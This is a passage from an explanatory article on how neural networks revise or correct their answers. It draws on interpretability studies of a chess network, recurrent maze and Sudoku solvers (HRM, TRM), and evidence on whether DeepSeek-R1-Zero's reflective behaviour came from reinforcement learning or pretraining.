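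Cruz tested alternatives on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so the network uses information about the future of both lines. This does not show that it compares them before the output, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so weakening one line automatically makes the other more likely. Cruz also notes that the experiments cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

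More recent work suggests that the network processes candidate moves in parallel. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the activity of BT4, a newer Leela network, into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "a rook defends this square". For each of the two most likely moves in a position, the paper lists the 100 features that most influence the move's probability. On average, only 7.05% of the features in the combined set appeared in both lists, and 1.63% when the network was confident.

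In confident positions, removing a feature changed other features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the rival move by only 1.8%. BT4's features for the two moves seem to develop largely separately until the output compares them, whereas in the Sokoban network the failure of one route releases another that it had been suppressing. A network like BT4 can reject a bad move without ever having chosen it.

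### Right moves that later layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads out each layer's move choices by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remains to the policy head. In a tournament among the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, then slowly to 1,082 at layer 10, before jumping to 2,268 at the final output. The middle layers' ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, so the later layers do more than strengthen an early preference.

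The network's preferred move can also switch back and forth between layers. In the puzzle with the winning knight sacrifice, the sacrifice is already the top move in layers 6 to 8. Other moves rank above it in layers 9 and 10 and again in layer 12, but it ends with a probability of 87.5%.

In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first in at least one middle layer but not in the output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles, and all 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong in the search experiment are of this kind. In one, Black can sacrifice the queen and give checkmate with the next move. The sacrifice ranks first from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability reaches 57%. The last layer cuts it to 35.99% and raises a losing pawn move to 36.12%, so the network chooses the pawn move.

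The look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. The same patching experiment gives the same pattern, and cutting the same link in layer 12 still has a large effect in more than 10% of cases. A probe can read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, lowers its rank.

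In the puzzles where the network discards the winning move, 87.3% of the winning lines include a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of these puzzles the network switches to a quiet move. To test whether a general preference for safety was responsible, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. In ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

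They then worked out which change in the activations would reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, and applied it at layer 13. The network now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random changes helped much less. These results support the explanation, but the changed network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the benefit must come from more aggressive play in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice.

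The preference for safety was probably useful in the games the network learned from. Leela's training procedure would not have taught it to discard the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the self-play search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of the visits, so the policy head would have learned to play that move if the positions had appeared in training. They most likely never did, and the network applied its usual preference for safety to positions where it fails.

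The value head favours the winning move in 97.0% of these puzzles, but the researchers had to play each move and run the network again to make this comparison. In the original position, the value head gives the player only a 21.6% chance of winning on average. After the winning move, this rises to 75.6%. The network therefore has no clear evaluation in favour of the winning move when it chooses in a single pass. The search gets this information by trying moves and evaluating the positions they lead to, which is how it solves nearly all of these puzzles.

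### Are changes between layers self-correction?

The changes between layers improve the network's play overall, but some make it worse. The published figures imply that the last layer changed the network's preferred move from wrong to right in about 5,500 of the solved puzzles and from right to wrong in 3,781 of the forgotten ones. The collections leave out puzzles that no layer solved, so these numbers do not give the network's true rates of correction and damage, but they do show that a late change is far from a reliable sign of improvement.

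Changes from right to wrong do not rule out self-correction, since an attempt to correct an error can fail. Self-correction requires the network to drop a move because it has detected a fault in it. Some evidence suggests that look-ahead affects which move ranks first. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was active and the right move still led just before the last layer. Cutting the link in layer 12 removed that move from the top in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. In these cases the network had a good reason to favour the right move, but this does not show that it had detected a fault in the move it favoured before.

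An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to showing that the network detects a fault in a move. In one position, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen. The researchers copied the signal for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto the pawn's square, which no rook defended, and the probability of the capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network can therefore lower a move's probability when it represents a refutation of that move. However, this signal comes from the first layer, before the network has done much to form a preference, so the result doesn't show how the network abandons a move it already prefers, only how it evaluates one.

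A middle layer's top-ranked move may also not be a provisional choice. The network would not play it if time ran out, whereas the search would play its most visited move. The readout shows only what the policy head would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. A stronger test would resemble the Sokoban experiment in which researchers removed the signal that a route was blocked and the network kept its bad plan. In chess, they would have to find the signal against a middle layer's top-ranked move, remove it, and check whether that move remained the top choice at the output. Until that is done, these changes are better described as reranking, some of it guided by look-ahead, than as self-correction.

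The fixed number of layers sets a firmer limit. The network studied in most of these experiments has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each position passes through them once. The network cannot send a failed idea back to an earlier layer or spend longer on a difficult position. If look-ahead through the link in layer 12 shows that a move fails, the network has only two layers left to find another. Such a network does better to evaluate several candidate moves in parallel, as BT4 seems to do, than to try them one after another.

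The layers still allow a few steps of revision, but not an open-ended series of attempts. The network also cannot resume its computation at the next move, because its input includes the seven previous positions but none of its earlier activations. It therefore has no stored plan to revise, whereas the Sokoban agent carries its plan from one move to the next.

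## Networks that revise without reinforcement learning

Being able to store a plan and keep working on it may matter more for self-correction than reward does. Some supervised networks can be used to test this, because they also rework a stored state, but training adjusts their weights to bring their output closer to a worked solution instead of to increase a reward. If such a network learns to replace a wrong provisional answer, reinforcement learning is not necessary for self-correction.

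### Repairing a solved maze

Bansal, Emam and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 9-by-9 mazes in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). The input is a picture of the maze, and the target is a map of the same size with the shortest path marked. The network passes its internal state through the same block of layers up to 30 times and then outputs a path. The training data give the correct path but do not specify what any single pass should do.

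The best networks had two additions. The first, called recall, feeds the maze back in on every pass:

$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the maze, $\phi_k$ is the state after pass $k$, and $r$ is the repeated block. The second addition is a progressive loss. The training program runs the network for a random number of passes, then trains it to reach the solution from this new starting point in a random number of further passes. This trains the network to improve partial solutions that may contain errors.

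With both recall and the progressive loss, the networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Without the progressive loss they solved 83%, and without recall they failed at this size.

Bansal and colleagues then let trained networks run for 50 passes, long enough to solve a maze, before interfering. When they erased the state, a network with recall solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, it returned to the solution for the maze in its input. When they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, it corrected its path within a few passes.

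Recovering after the state is erased is not self-correction, because the network has no wrong answer to abandon. The other two tests come closer, because the network holds a finished path that conflicts with the maze and replaces it. However, the experimenters created the conflict, so these tests do not show that the network finds and repairs its own mistakes. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) found that such networks failed in several ways when the test mazes differed from the training mazes in more than size. It remained uncertain whether they had learned a general algorithm.

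### Reworking an answer to a hard puzzle

A network solving a difficult Sudoku has more opportunity to correct its own mistakes. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a dataset on which a conventional solving program has to backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. The paper's model, HRM, has 27 million parameters. It starts from random weights and learns each task from about 1,000 examples, with many shuffled copies of each Sudoku.

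HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each with its own state. Its training loop works as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state several times, and then the slow module updates its state once. The network repeats this cycle to complete a segment.
2. The network reads a complete answer from the slow state. The training program compares it with the solution and updates the weights.
3. The next segment starts from the states that the previous one left behind, but its gradient does not flow back into earlier segments. The loop continues for up to 16 segments.

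Each segment has the same target, so a segment that inherits a wrong answer learns to improve it.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). A single two-layer network replaces both modules and keeps two states, an answer state for the current answer and a working state for intermediate work. It updates the working state six times and the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per segment.

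The table compares both designs with a transformer that answers in one pass. Maze-Hard requires finding the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and the ARC-AGI tests require finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass transformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
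| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

A shortage of examples does not fully explain the one-pass transformer's failure at Sudoku, because one that Wang and colleagues trained on 3.8 million puzzles still solved only 16.9%. Repetition alone is not enough either. Replacing TRM's attention with a simpler way of mixing information between squares improved its Sudoku score but reduced its maze score to zero, even though the loop was the same.

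### Which parts of the loop matter

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by the benchmark's organisers, reports that HRM scored 32% and 2% on hidden tasks from the two versions of the test. An ordinary transformer of the same size, put into HRM's training loop, came within about five points of HRM. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight segments doubled it. The repeated segments therefore contributed far more than the division into fast and slow modules.

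In ablations, TRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme fell most, from 87.4% to 56.5%, when the gradient covered only the last updates of a cycle instead of the whole cycle. The score fell to 71.9% when TRM had a single state, which seemed to show that it needed separate answer and working states.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) showed in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that a single state is enough if parts of it change at different speeds and the network reads its answer only from the slow parts. Their model beat their retrained Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on mazes. A plain single-state version solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but at most 57.4% of new ones. The slow readout seems to help by preventing memorisation.

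Training a network with more segments does not necessarily make it revise more afterwards. ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 segments and then allowed it only one at test time. It still scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one segment, and allowing further segments at test time added less than that. On ARC, training with more segments therefore seems largely to improve the network's first answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that extra steps at test time brought the largest gains on arithmetic and Sudoku, and limited gains on mazes and ARC.

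HRM does contain a small piece of reinforcement learning. After each segment, an extra output estimates the value of halting and of continuing. It learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. Halting earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, while continuing earns nothing immediately. Before the last permitted segment, the target for continuing is

$$G_{\text{continue}}^m = \max\big(Q_{\text{halt}}^{m+1},\, Q_{\text{continue}}^{m+1}\big)$$

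where $m$ is the current segment and each $Q$ is the network's own estimate for the next one. If the network expects a 30% chance of being right now and an 80% chance after another segment, it should continue.

HRM's Q-learning component mainly saves training time by moving on from solved puzzles, and in the standard tests the network runs all 16 segments regardless. TRM replaces it with a supervised prediction of whether the current answer is correct. TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with this replacement and 86.1% with Q-learning, so reinforcement learning is not the source of these results.

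### Correcting an answer or guessing again

Wang and colleagues read out HRM's intermediate answers and observed that on Sudoku they resembled a depth-first search with backtracking. Later experiments confirm that the network revises its answers usefully, but they do not show that it does so because it has detected an error.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with other networks on Sudoku-Extreme. HRM and two simpler recurrent transformers steadily reduced the number of wrong cells over 16 steps. A one-pass transformer stayed above 30 wrong cells, as did a network whose only recurrence was reading the board one cell at a time. The improvement comes from returning to the same problem. Freezing HRM's slow state after the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, so later updates to that state improve the answer.

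The steady average hides abrupt changes on individual puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error often stays level for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. Sometimes the state settles near a wrong answer and later jumps to the right one, and sometimes it stays near the wrong answer. They conclude that HRM is guessing and tends to keep the first stable answer it reaches.

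They also suggest why the network gets stuck. In one example, the wrong answer broke fewer Sudoku rules than the answers around it, so the network couldn't reach the solution by reducing rule violations at every step. It had to pass through slightly worse answers first.

Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read rule violations from HRM's activations with roughly 90% accuracy, but removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random ones. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, removing the signal that a route was blocked made it keep its bad plan. HRM clearly replaces wrong answers, but the evidence that it detects what is wrong with them is much weaker.

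HRM can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ren and Liu gave it puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, and it kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. It had been trained on very hard puzzles and had little training in keeping a finished solution unchanged. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles removed this problem and raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

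### Solving a problem without recognising failure

Networks can also learn about failed attempts by predicting the next token in examples of them. Two studies from 2026 trained small transformers this way, without reward, and both found that the models do not automatically learn to recognise failure.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained a transformer on 5,000 records of a conventional solver at work. Their main task was 3-SAT, in which the solver must choose true or false for each of 50 variables so that every condition in a long list holds. The transformer learned to predict the solver's next action, either a new assignment or a backtrack. An outside program worked out the consequences of each assignment, exposed any contradiction and carried out the backtracks.

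The right time to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search, but an ordinary transformer also used the history that led to it. When Phua and colleagues gave it the same state with two different histories, it chose the same action in only 71.4% of 28,420 pairs. It solved 16.5% of problems when given the whole history and 4.8% when given only the problem and the current state.

They then changed the attention so that each decision could draw on the problem and the current state but not on earlier decisions. With the same data and loss, the new model solved 93.4% of problems from the current state alone. Changing the architecture thus had a large effect on a system that was learning to backtrack by imitation. However, the model only had to respond to contradictions that the outside program had exposed. Attempts to teach it to predict dead ends earlier did not help.

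*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separated solving from recognising failure more directly. The transformer learned to find paths through a fixed network of nodes with one-way links. The prompt gave only a start and a target, so the model had to learn the links from example paths.

The model needs the current node and the target to choose the next step. It also needs the previous node to detect that its last step used a link that does not exist. Training on correct paths encourages only the ability to choose the next step. A model trained this way attended to the previous node 0.88 times as much as to an average earlier node.

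Feng and colleagues then added training examples with one impossible step followed by an "abort" token. The loss applied only to that token, so the model did not learn to imitate the mistake. The attention ratio rose to 2.52. After an impossible step, the model gave the abort token a probability of 98.7%. When they changed only the previous node so that the step became valid, the probability fell to 0.1%, which is strong evidence that the model detects the fault itself.

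An outside program discarded the attempt and started again from the prompt, so the model did not repair its own path. With these retries, the larger models returned valid paths in 98.9–99.7% of cases, compared with 95.0–98.3% without abort training. In a separate maze task, retries raised the share of valid answers by 9.3 percentage points. But 20–23% of answers still ended in the wrong place, because all the errors in the training data were collisions with walls.

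Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sukai Huang and colleagues in which models learned to recognise their mistakes, but their corrections did not produce more valid plans.

### Pressure on outcomes or reward in particular

The maze networks, HRM, TRM and the recurrent Sokoban agents all apply the same weights repeatedly, keep a state that later passes can overwrite, and are trained to produce correct results without prescribed intermediate steps. One explanation for their behaviour is that any training for correct results encourages revision in a network that can iterate. Alternatively, reward may contribute something that a supervised loss cannot.

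The first explanation accounts for more of the evidence. It covers both the supervised networks and the DRC variants, and it fits the limits of the Sokoban ResNet, which also learned from reward but kept no plan between moves. TRM and the Sokoban agent also learn by a similar mechanism, with gradients running back through a cycle of updates in TRM and through ticks in the agent.

Reward could still produce better error detection, since the clearest evidence of a network dropping a plan because of a fault comes from one trained with reward on Sokoban. But researchers have examined that network more closely, and a blocked route is easier to trace than a conflict spread across a Sudoku board. Settling the question would require training the same network on the same puzzles, once with reward and once without, and counting how often each version replaces a failed plan.

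Self-correction does not require reinforcement learning. The maze networks learned without it to replace a path that no longer fitted the maze, and language models may learn to write out reflections from pretraining text. Architecture also affects whether a network revises, but no single feature guarantees that it will.

Reinforcement learning has two practical advantages. First, it needs no worked answers. HRM, TRM and the maze networks all learned from solved puzzles, whereas the Sokoban agent needed only a program that could detect when a box was on a target. Second, it rewards any successful solution. A maze may have several shortest paths, but *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that Maze-Hard counts only the one in its answer key as correct.

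The second advantage is learning when more computation is worth the time. Supervised networks can do part of this. The same paper found that two looped networks took longer to stop on harder Sudokus, and TRM learns to predict whether its answer is already correct. But TRM needs an answer key during training to learn this, and it does not learn whether another pass would help enough to justify the extra time. The Sokoban agent learned to pace before difficult levels even though every step reduced its reward.

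## The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what its base model already did

The Sokoban agent started from random weights, so its ability to revise a plan came entirely from training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on trillions of tokens of text, including many passages in which people catch their own mistakes. The reward could have created R1-Zero's habit of reflection or only amplified it, depending on what this base model already did.

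### What DeepSeek reported

R1-Zero's prompt told it to reason before answering but did not mention checking, reflecting or any other strategy. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek kept the prompt this simple to see what the model would develop by itself. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens.

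The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and rearranges the result into a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then says it will re-evaluate step by step and starts again by squaring both sides.

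DeepSeek's excerpt omits the lines just before the interruption and ends before the model reaches an answer. The algebra before the omitted lines is correct, and the second attempt starts with the same step as the first. The example therefore shows the model signaling a revision and starting over, but it doesn't show an error or a correction.

DeepSeek has become more cautious about where this behaviour came from. It originally wrote that reflection and similar behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment", a passage quoted in Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). The later text and the journal version say only that these behaviours appeared to emerge organically. An appendix comes close to describing amplification when it adds that exposure to reasoning traces enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions,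 from which reinforcement learning could identify and improve the good ones.

The same appendix material includes counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. But the answers also got longer, and words such as "but" and "however" turn up in any long argument.

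*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives a rough idea of how much longer R1-Zero's answers are than its base model's. On 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206, both increases of about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, and the answers in its own sample grew by a similar factor, those words became no more common per page of text.

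The word "wait" was almost absent early in R1-Zero's training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However, at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. An answer that hits the limit before giving a result gets no accuracy reward, so a higher limit makes a long recheck less risky. The published account does not show how much of the rise in "wait" came from the higher limit.

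### Reflection in the base model

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports a test of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 500 questions, using R1-Zero's prompt format. The base model already wrote "Aha!", "Let's check if we made an error" and similar phrases. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it stopped mid-calculation, inserted the stage direction "awkward silence", and wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave the correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. The stage direction looks very much like something from an internet forum.

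These examples show that the habit existed before reinforcement learning, but not how strong it was. The researchers counted a question as showing reflection if both a list of phrases and a language model judge detected it in at least one of eight answers. Under that rule, a model that reflected in only 10% of its answers would show reflection on about 57% of questions. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, which is consistent with reinforcement learning amplifying an existing habit.

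R1-Zero's answers were not reliably more accurate when they included reflection. The researchers took the questions on which the model had reflected in at least one of eight answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because the model may reflect mainly when a solution is already going badly.

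Because DeepSeek's pretraining data contained some answers written by OpenAI's models, the base model might also have picked up the style of an earlier reasoning model. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

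The test makes it unlikely that the gain in accuracy came from copying o1. It does not rule out that the model learned from human examples of reflection, and DeepSeek reports no count of reflections for this model. Other researchers have since traced the word "wait" through successive generations of models. The result also shows how much depends on the base model. In DeepSeek's early attempts, a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model did not improve meaningfully on the AIME because they began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than either, but its developers had specialised it in mathematics.

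### Two problems with before-and-after comparisons

A longer answer can seem like a sign of more careful thought, but part of the growth may come from the training formula. In the version of GRPO that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* analyses, the advantage of an answer is divided by its length, so each token receives a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0006 if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00006 if it has 10,000. The formula therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers it favours the short ones.

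The researchers removed this bias and compared the original and corrected formulas on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the original formula, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected formula prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. With both formulas, though, answers got longer while the reward was rising, so the bias explains only some of the growth.

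The prompt can also make a base model look worse than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt format. Reinforcement learning raised both scores to roughly 40%, an apparent gain of about 7 points with the question alone and 32 points with R1-Zero's format. A researcher who used only R1-Zero's format would therefore credit reinforcement learning with some ability that the model already had.

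Models with similarly low scores before reinforcement learning can also improve by very different amounts. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.3% before reinforcement learning and 6.8% after it. With extra pretraining on mathematics, including questions joined to their answers, the same model started at 0.1% and reached 20.7%.

### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

A base model that writes "wait" may still be unable to fix anything. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tests the ability to correct errors, using 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developers saved partway through training, and none of these had undergone reinforcement learning. The main test works as follows:

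1. The researchers take a question with a correct worked solution.
2. They have a stronger model insert small errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, so that the solution leads to a wrong answer.
3. They add "Wait," to the end of the faulty solution.
4. The checkpoint continues the text, and the researchers check whether it reaches the right answer.

Another version of the test uses the model's own mistakes. The researchers keep only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong, add "Wait," to the end of the checkpoint's wrong solution, and let it continue. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model had to find an input that would make a short program produce a given output. It first gave that output as its answer. After "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and found a correct input.

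The researchers ran both versions on six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, giving 240 combinations of question set and checkpoint. The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 combinations and at least one of their own errors in 154. The threshold was low, since a single success was enough for a checkpoint to count and one set of planted errors contains 9,070 problems.

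The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining averaged 0.76 across the six sets with planted errors, but only about 0.36 with the models' own errors. In the latter case, it ranged from 0.09 on general knowledge to 0.69 on one of the coding sets. The questions in the version with the models' own errors were harder by design, since every checkpoint had failed them.

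With more pretraining, models became more likely to acknowledge their own errors, even where they hardly improved at fixing them. On a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation with pretraining was 0.75 for explicitly acknowledging an error but 0.26 for reaching the right answer. Here too, detecting an error and repairing it are separate abilities, and pretraining seems to teach models to express doubt more reliably than it teaches them to correct their mistakes.

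To find out what the word "Wait," contributes, the researchers compared three endings for the faulty solutions: no marker, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy improved with pretraining even without a marker. The accuracy after "Wait," closely followed a weighted average:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of cases in which the model explicitly acknowledges an error after "Wait,". Its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake" is $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$, and its accuracy with no marker when it acknowledges no error is $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$. As an invented example, suppose these accuracies are 60% and 20%. The model then solves 32% of the problems if it acknowledges an error 30% of the time, and 48% if it does so 70% of the time.

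Under this formula, amplification alone could improve self-correction. If training raised $e$ without making the model any better at repairing an error it has acknowledged, accuracy would still rise by half in this example.

It also shows the limit of the evidence from pretraining. In most of these tests, the experimenters supplied both a wrong solution and the word "Wait,". A model that can continue well from that point might almost never write the word unprompted. Reinforcement learning could still teach it to write the word on its own, and to do so when its solution is wrong.

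### What other training runs show

If self-correction appeared at a single moment in training, the frequency of reflective words might suddenly jump. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, looked for such a jump and found none. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The average answer grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common over the first 1,800 steps, and some self-reflection was already present by step 10.

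The model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this was not strictly zero-RL. But Xie and colleagues also tried the corresponding base model, and its curves for accuracy, length and reward were nearly identical.

A jump would not have proved that the behaviour was new, because steady amplification of an existing behaviour can also look sudden. Suppose the odds that an answer contains "wait" start at one in 1,000 and double every 500 steps. After 2,500 steps, only 3% of answers contain the word, but after 5,000 steps 51% do. On a graph with a linear scale, the word seems to appear suddenly in the second half of training, although its odds grew at the same rate throughout. R1-Zero's late burst of "wait" could have the same explanation.

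Xie and colleagues also found that answers containing "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than answers without it, while answers containing "reevaluate" earned lower ones. The unhyphenated form hardly ever occurred, so that result may be chance. They suggest that the model does better with words it saw more often in pretraining. Either way, the difference has little to do with self-correction, which is a reason to distrust counts of single words.

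In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with the same settings, an outcome reward and about 8,000 mathematics problems each. They had GPT-4o label each answer for behaviours such as verification, backtracking and enumeration (working through the possible cases), rather than searching for particular words. The table shows six of the models and their average scores on a group of mathematics tests.

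| Base model | Score before | Score after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
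| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Little change from a high level |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Little change from a high level |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | Low throughout |

The same reward affected the models very differently. The two Qwen models improved by about 15 points and wrote longer answers, but did not verify or backtrack noticeably more often. Most early replications of R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, so they were a poor test of whether reflection emerges.

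Mistral-7B is a possible counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient for self-correction. Its score more than tripled during training, and on school mathematics it rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, with no noticeable growth in self-correcting behaviours. But its training was unstable and many of its longer answers were incoherent, so one could object that it never trained properly. The Qwen models do not have this problem, but they already reflected before reinforcement learning.

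In contrast, Zeng and colleagues say that reflection emerged from scratch in Mistral-Small-24B. This is the best evidence in this group that reinforcement learning can do more than modestly amplify existing behavior. Even so, a rate of "nearly 0%" means the base model may already have reflected occasionally. If 500 answers contained no backtracking, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would give reinforcement learning some examples to strengthen.

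The kind of training problem matters as well as the base model. *SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics alone, on code alone, and on both. After training on mathematics alone, the model re-examined its steps and tried to reason step by step on coding tasks too. After training on code alone, it mostly wrote short solutions directly, even though its coding scores improved.

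The evidence is sample answers and length curves, which cannot show how often the model corrected itself. But the base model was the same in each case, so differences between models' priors cannot explain the contrast. Revising may increase reward less on coding problems, or the base model may rarely write reasoning before code, since most published programs leave out the programmer's false starts.

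### When would an ability count as new?

A model may reflect more often and still solve only problems that it could already solve with luck. To test whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

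Yang Yue and colleagues made this measure central to the dispute in 2025. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models at $k=1$, but that the base models matched or outperformed them at large $k$. They interpret this to mean that the reward makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, and may also make it stop producing some of the rarer ones.

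An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 72% chance of solving B, for an average of 86%, while the trained model averages 50% because it still never solves B.

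In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued instead that reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. Zeng and colleagues found supporting evidence in a much shorter run. After training, Mistral-Small-24B beat its base model by 13 to 30 points on two sets of competition problems, at every value of $k$ up to 128. Its success rate with one attempt exceeded the base model's with eight.

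This result is hard to explain as a reshuffling of the base model's 128 most likely answers, though the base model could still overtake the trained model at larger $k$. The base model may also have wasted many of its attempts, since Zeng and colleagues note that base models often follow instructions badly and fail to stop at the end of an answer. Learning to answer readably would raise pass@k without improving reasoning.

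Results at very large values of $k$ are hard to interpret because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A base model that catches up at such values may have found a valid solution or may have reached the right number by chance.

More importantly for self-correction, pass@k does not measure how a model reached its answer, so a model could score higher by making fewer mistakes rather than by correcting them. A more direct test would be to sample the base model thousands of times and count the answers in which it makes an error, abandons it and reaches the right result. If a small share of answers did this, reinforcement learning would have amplified self-correction that the base model already had, perhaps enormously. If none did in a very large sample, that would be good evidence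 that training had combined simpler behaviors into something new, as it did for the small transformer that learned to search trees.

### A trillion-parameter run

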